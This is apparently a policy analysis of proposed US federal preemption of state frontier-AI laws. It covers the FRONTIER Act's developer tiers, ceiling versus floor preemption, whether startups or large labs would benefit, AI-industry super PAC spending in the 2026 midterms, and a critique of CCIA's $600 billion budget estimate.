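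Industry groups also argue that preemption would help the federal budget. Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, estimated in November 2025 that it would improve the budget by about $600 billion through 2035, with about $561 billion of that coming from extra tax revenue due to faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate is also for preempting state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging a bill limited to a few frontier developers.

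On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft and the first detailed proposal to trade preemption for federal rules. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). State rules on how businesses use AI could have continued. In exchange, frontier developers would have had to follow federal rules on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and the draft provided for independent organizations to verify their safety work.

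Critics thought the draft gave up too much state authority. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, objected that it would replace a state floor with a federal ceiling, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Under a ceiling, a state that discovered a new danger could only ask Congress to act. In Trahan's state, Common Cause Massachusetts, the Disability Law Center and local chapters of the progressive group Indivisible asked her in a letter to reconsider, Axios reported in *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

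Arnold and Bullock agreed that the draft should not pass as written, but called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI. They thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". Their position seems the better response to the ceiling objection, because how much a ceiling harms the public depends on how high it is and how many subjects it covers, and Congress can change both.

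### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan, joined by two more members from each party, introduced a shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it. The bill's financial tests cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliates.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added |
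|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a risk framework that meets federal minimums; commission a yearly compliance audit; report regularly on risks from internal use; register with the government |
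| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a federally licensed verifier to assess whether its safeguards are adequate, with reports at least every six months |

An auditor would check whether a company had followed its own framework, much as Illinois will require from 2028. A verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, which none of the three state laws requires. The bill's weak point is its test for "good enough", which requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects enormous benefits could use that test to defend a considerable risk.

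A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable if the secretary made a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

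For other violations, the maximum penalty is generally $1 million per day. State attorneys general who opt in could sue for it, but a federal suit over the same violation would pause theirs. Their ability to sue partly addresses the worry that a federal agency might neglect to enforce the law after the states had given up their own laws.

The federal tiers would also cover some companies that California's heaviest duties do not. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion on AI over three years and earned $100 million would be a large developer under the federal bill but not under California's SB 53, which requires more than $500 million in annual revenue. But the Commerce Department could raise the federal thresholds, not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models. The bill also leaves out the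 June draft's whistleblower protections.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors describe it as narrow. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said it covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models". Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called it "not perfect" but wanted a bill that could pass, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office.

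### Which state laws it would override

Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification of how developers manage it, and incident reporting. Lori Trahan's office, in its *Section-by-Section Summary*, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws it is aimed at. Four savings clauses protect other state powers:

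- generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers
- rules for deployers and users, including consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws, provided they put no substantive duties on developers over how they build, test or release models
- laws protecting minors from harm by AI systems
- rules on state governments' own purchase and use of AI

This is much narrower than the June draft's ban on laws targeting model development. Colorado's original act, which the executive order singled out, would mostly have survived because its duties concerned discrimination, not catastrophic risk. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, since they fall outside the three areas.

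Section 9 also leaves in place some of the conflicts that companies complain about most. At a panel on December 1, Schruers cited the conflict between online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages and other rules that restrict the personal data they would need to do it. The savings clause for minors expressly protects state rules on age verification.

In other ways, Section 9 reaches further than its sponsors suggest. The federal duties apply only to companies above 10^26 operations, but the preemption clause protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. A state could not require catastrophic-risk disclosures from a smaller developer, even though the bill would not require them either. The incident-reporting clause covers safety and security incidents whether or not they are catastrophic. The word "new" is also unclear. Trahan's office evidently reads it to include duties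 in the three existing laws, but a state could argue that it covers only obligations imposed later.

The preemption would also be permanent, because the bill dropped the June draft's three-year limit. Keith reports that Fiefia, at the same panel, criticized the limit as though it were still in the bill, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." His objection applies even more strongly to a permanent ban.

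### From a ceiling to a floor

On November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won the House in the midterm elections, Trahan published a revised summary that replaces Section 9's ceiling with "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override only state laws that are less protective. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. The election seems to have given her room to ask for more, though groups in Massachusetts had been pressing her since June.

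The revision largely answers the ceiling objection but takes away most of what the industry would have gained. Schruers said at the panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the real question is whether the country has a harmonized approach. If the federal standard were a floor, a developer would still have to follow the strictest state on every point. Its main gain would be relief from weaker state rules that duplicate the federal ones, such as having to report an incident to California after already reporting it to the federal government.

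A floor also requires someone to decide which law is "more protective". This is easy when the laws differ by a single number, as with California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, which is weaker than the federal 72-hour deadline. It is harder when each law is stricter in a different way. New York can fine a repeat offender $3 million, while the federal bill allows $1 million for each day a violation continues, so the answer depends on how long the violation lasts. If judges compared whole statutes, one weak provision might cause an otherwise stricter state law to be preempted. If they compared provisions one at a time, states would keep their toughest rules and companies would have to comply with the combination.

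Congress could let the Commerce Department decide which state laws are more protective than the federal standard, which would be faster than waiting for lawsuits. But an administration hostile to state AI laws could find that few of them are. Leaving the decision to judges would make the outcome less political but keep companies uncertain for years. Butler prefers that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts under the ordinary rules of preemption. States would then have less reason to go further, although a high federal standard would be harder to get through the Senate.

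### Where the bills stand in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no later action. Like every pending bill, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Broadband Breakfast's late-November coverage looks ahead to the new Congress and mentions no attempt to add preemption to this year's defense bill or another year-end measure.

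Democrats will control the House from January, which makes a broad moratorium like the one the House passed in 2025 very unlikely and Trahan's floor the probable starting point for negotiations. But Trump can veto a bill, and he has asked for a single federal standard that forbids conflicting state laws. Senators in the minority can still filibuster a bill. A compromise might set a ceiling on a few subjects, such as incident reports, and a floor on the rest.

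## Would preemption help startups or the largest companies?

Supporters of preemption often argue that it would protect startups, which cannot afford to follow a different AI law in every state. Opponents reply that it would mainly help the largest companies. Who benefits depends on which state laws Congress overrides. Startups would gain most if Congress overrode laws on how businesses use AI, such as rules for hiring software. The frontier laws that the FRONTIER Act targets apply almost entirely to a few large developers.

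### How startups entered the argument

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made startups a political cause in July 2024 with *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). Its founders called startups "Little Tech", in contrast to "Big Tech incumbents", and described bad government policies as the greatest threat to startups. They argued that companies, once dominant, use politics to obtain laws that new competitors cannot afford to follow, a process known as regulatory capture. They promised to support or oppose politicians on this issue alone, regardless of party. Their definition doesn't make clear which group a lab like OpenAI belongs to, since it was young but already far larger than a typical startup.

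California's legislators were debating SB 1047 that summer, and the firm campaigned against it. In September a commentary in The Washington Times (2024) argued that onerous rules in California could affect the whole country, because so much of the industry is there, and that Congress could respond with preemption.

A large company that wants rules written in its favor can more easily persuade one Congress than 50 legislatures, so the argument about regulatory capture does not by itself support preemption. Anyone who worries about capture and still wants preemption has to believe that one federal law that incumbents helped to write would hurt startups less than many state laws would.

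The firm's staff also worked on the legal case against state laws. In September 2025 Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy published a paper for the firm on the Commerce Clause and state AI legislation. Thierer, a policy analyst, cited it in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee. Trump's December order suggested that the Justice Department use the Commerce Clause against states. In January 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups listed promoting competition among the benefits of temporary preemption (Americans for Prosperity, *Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter*, 2026).

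Critics, including Representative Pallone in May 2025, described the same policy as a favor to large companies. Others, from Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, to Democrats and advocacy groups, have called preemption an amnesty for Big Tech. Critics generally use "Big Tech" to include AI labs such as OpenAI as well as Meta and Google. "Amnesty" describes the moratorium fairly well, because it would have lifted state duties and required nothing in return. The word fits the FRONTIER Act badly, because the act would impose heavier duties on the largest labs than any state now does.

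Some critics also doubt that Andreessen Horowitz speaks for startups. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) notes that Marc Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years. That conflict of interest doesn't refute the firm's argument, and a venture firm does earn money when small companies grow.

By November 2026, large technology companies had become a common target for Democrats. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) collects examples from midterm victory speeches. "I do not work for data centers," said Sherrod Brown, who had just won a Senate seat in Ohio.

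### What the companies asked for

The established technology companies mostly wanted preemption. Microsoft and Meta made the 2025 moratorium a top priority. The trade group CCIA, which according to CFO Dive lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, supported preemption in Congress and opposed individual state bills. This complicates the Little Tech argument, because if state AI laws protected incumbents from new competitors, incumbents would have a reason to keep them. A supporter of the argument could answer that the laws cost every company money but cost startups more.

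CCIA has shown less public enthusiasm for preemption that comes with federal duties. In July, Trahan's office published praise for the FRONTIER Act from nine organizations, and Broadband Breakfast notes that CCIA was not among them.

OpenAI has changed its approach the most. In 2025 Sam Altman told Congress that complying with 50 sets of rules would be hard. By September 2026 the company was asking for mandatory federal rules and also trying to influence state laws. It even asked California to toughen a law it had once fought. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, calls the industry's turn to state lawmaking "reverse federalism" (Stan, 2026, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*). If enough large states pass similar laws, companies get something close to a national standard without waiting for Congress. California, New York and Illinois had already shown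 that this could work for frontier models.

Stan thinks these positions are consistent because OpenAI wants to help write the rules wherever legislators make them. That is plausible, but a company could also want similar state laws simply because they are cheaper to follow. Either way, the strategy weakens the claim that only preemption can prevent a patchwork of state laws, at least for frontier developers.

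Anthropic has been more willing to support state regulation. It asked for changes to SB 1047 in 2024 and endorsed SB 53 in 2025. Citation Needed, writer Molly White's project tracking political money in technology, mentions critics who suspect that Anthropic favors policies that would benefit its own business. A law like SB 53 would do little to keep startups out of the market, because it exempts small companies from its heaviest duties. It more likely benefits Anthropic by requiring large rivals to do safety work that Anthropic already does.

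### The super PACs

Both camps also spent money on elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the Leading the Future network launched in August 2025 with a planned $100 million. The network supports light regulation and one national framework that overrides state laws.

Four people gave nearly all the money the campaign's lead committee had raised by the end of March 2026. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, out of a total of $75.5 million. The only company among the top donors was the AI search business Perplexity, which gave $100,000. Andreessen and Horowitz had written that their firm's political work was "entirely focused"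 on defending Little Tech, yet startups paid for almost none of this campaign. Small companies rarely have money to spend on elections, so startups may support the campaign without funding it.

The network's full finances are less clear. It announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but its three super PACs had reported only about $76 million by July. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors.

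The rival Public First network wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*) but barred it from spending the money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic's staff also donated to the network's super PACs, including $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Meta ran its own committees to influence AI policy in Texas and California, and joined Google in backing another, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

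The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Groups that favor AI safety rules spent $19 million supporting him, according to Fortune (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and told both companies he would not take his cues from either of them.

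The RAISE Act covers only frontier models, so very few startups would ever have to follow it. Yet Leading the Future spent more on defeating the act's co-author than on any other race, which suggests that the group's donors cared at least as much about rules for frontier labs as about small companies' costs.

In the general election, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered, including a South Carolina Senate race in which it spent $4.8 million. Most of its wins came in safe seats. The Democrats whom Public First backed won, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. One of those Democrats was Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who will be able to vote on preemption in the House. By Gage's count, groups that favor regulation outspent groups that oppose it over the whole cycle, $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

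These results are weak evidence of what voters think of preemption. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage cautions that the money's effect is hard to separate from that wave. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more voters named other issues, such as the cost of living.

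The money may matter less next time. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's employees objected. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and plans to compete in 2028.

### The case for startups, step by step

The argument that preemption would help startups begins with fixed costs. A company has to pay a lawyer to read a new law and an engineer to document its system whether it has ten customers or ten million. If complying with one state's hiring law cost $50,000, a startup with $5 million in revenue would spend 1 percent of its revenue on compliance, while a lab with $5 billion would spend 0.001 percent. This part of the argument is sound for any law that covers both companies.

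Another claim is that having to comply with different laws in 50 states multiplies a startup's costs. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, an average of 2.6 new laws per state. It predicts that each state could keep passing two or three a year, each conflicting with a law in another state. But a startup has to follow only the laws that cover its product, so a ban on sexual deepfakes costs a company that makes hiring software nothing. If five states accept the same risk assessment, the startup also pays for it only once. Few states have copied Colorado's broad law, and Colorado has since replaced it. The multiplied cost is therefore mostly a forecast, but the worry is reasonable because a company selling software online can have customers in every state long before it can afford a legal department.

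Supporters also need evidence that small companies bear the heaviest burden. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that 65 percent of small businesses worry about rising litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws, and that about a third may scale back. Those figures measure worry and intentions, not spending. The Chamber also lobbied for the moratorium, and many small businesses only use AI, which makes them the startups' customers. Crenshaw also cites a California privacy rule on algorithms with a projected cost of more than half a billion dollars, but that total covers all businesses and does not show how much small ones would pay. A better test would compare what companies of different sizes spend to comply with the same state law.

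Opponents of preemption reply that states already exempt startups from their strictest rules. That is largely true of frontier laws such as SB 53, but the argument doesn't work for a law like Colorado's original act, which could cover a very small software company.

Startups can also benefit from rules on larger companies. A business that builds its product on someone else's model cannot inspect how that model was trained, but it will be the first to hear from customers if the model fails. Published safety reports help it choose a supplier. If the law doesn't require large developers to disclose anything, the startup has to trust them or pay for its own tests.

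A good counterargument concerns models that anyone can download. Many startups depend on these because they are cheap and easy to modify. If a state made a large developer liable for what others did with its model, the developer might stop releasing such models, which would hurt startups even if the law didn't mention them. This was a serious worry about SB 1047 but is much less of one about SB 53, whose penalties are far smaller.

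### Where the $600 billion comes from

The most prominent figure in the debate is CCIA's estimate that preemption would improve the federal budget by $600 billion. S&P Global (2025) reported it as the saving from a ten-year pause on state laws. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) sets out the estimate's two parts in enough detail to check.

The smaller part is $39 billion in savings on government contracts. CCIA expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years, and estimates from its own research that AI raises workers' productivity by 15 percent. It assumes that preemption would increase the use of AI by 20 percent. Twenty percent of 15 percent is 3 percent, and 3 percent of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

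The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA bases this figure on a projection by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, or about $660 billion that year. The federal government collects about 17.3 percent of GDP, so the added GDP would bring in $114 billion in 2035 and $561 billion over the decade.

Penn Wharton estimated AI's effect on the economy, but CCIA's table wrongly attributes the whole gain to preemption. That would be right only if AI added nothing to growth for ten years without preemption. By contrast, CCIA's calculation for government contracts assumes that preemption raises the use of AI by just 20 percent. Applying the same 20 percent to tax revenue would reduce the $561 billion to about $112 billion, and CCIA gives no evidence for the 20 percent.

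The estimate also more than doubled in six months. In May, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) put the benefit at up to $269 billion. Contract savings were higher then, at $65 billion, because CCIA assumed that AI raised productivity by 25 percent. The total had grown by November because CCIA switched to a different projection of economic growth, not because of new information about state laws. Neither version measures companies' compliance spending, so neither can show whether startups or large companies would benefit more.

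### Two companies under three proposals

This comparison uses two example companies. The first is a startup with 30 employees that sells software for ranking job applicants and runs it on another company's model. The second is a frontier lab that has spent more than $10 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $5 billion, which puts it in the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

| | Hiring startup | Frontier lab |
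|---|---|---|
| House moratorium of 2025 | No state or city could enforce AI hiring laws against it for ten years | No state could enforce frontier laws or most other AI laws against it for ten years, and it would have no new federal duties |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | State hiring laws would still apply | Federal duties would replace state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |
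| FRONTIER Act with a floor | State hiring laws would still apply | Federal duties would apply, along with any stricter state rules |

Only one of the three, the moratorium, would have given the startup much relief. The startup could have ignored Colorado's original act, for example, though that relief would be worth less now that Colorado has a lighter law. But federal law against job discrimination would still have applied, so the startup would still have needed to test its software for bias.

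The lab would have gained more from the moratorium, mainly through protection from laws that states had not yet passed. Under a law like SB 1047, a violation that caused serious harm could have cost 10 percent of the computing bill for training a model, or $100 million on a $1 billion training run. Current state laws cost the lab little. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01 percent of a $10 billion budget.

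Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the startup would gain almost nothing, because the bill protects state rules for deployers and state civil rights laws. If the startup had trained its own model, it might count as an AI developer and avoid a new state rule on reporting security incidents. The lab would no longer have to follow three similar state laws on the subjects the bill covers, and no state could add requirements on those subjects. In exchange, the lab would have to pay for a licensed verifier, and the secretary of commerce could suspend its model. If the bill set only a federal minimum, states could add requirements for the lab, and the startup's position would hardly change.

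Unlike all three, a bill designed for the startup would replace conflicting state rules on hiring software with one federal rule, perhaps with lighter duties for small companies, and leave the frontier laws in place. But Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for preempting that kind of state rule is weaker.
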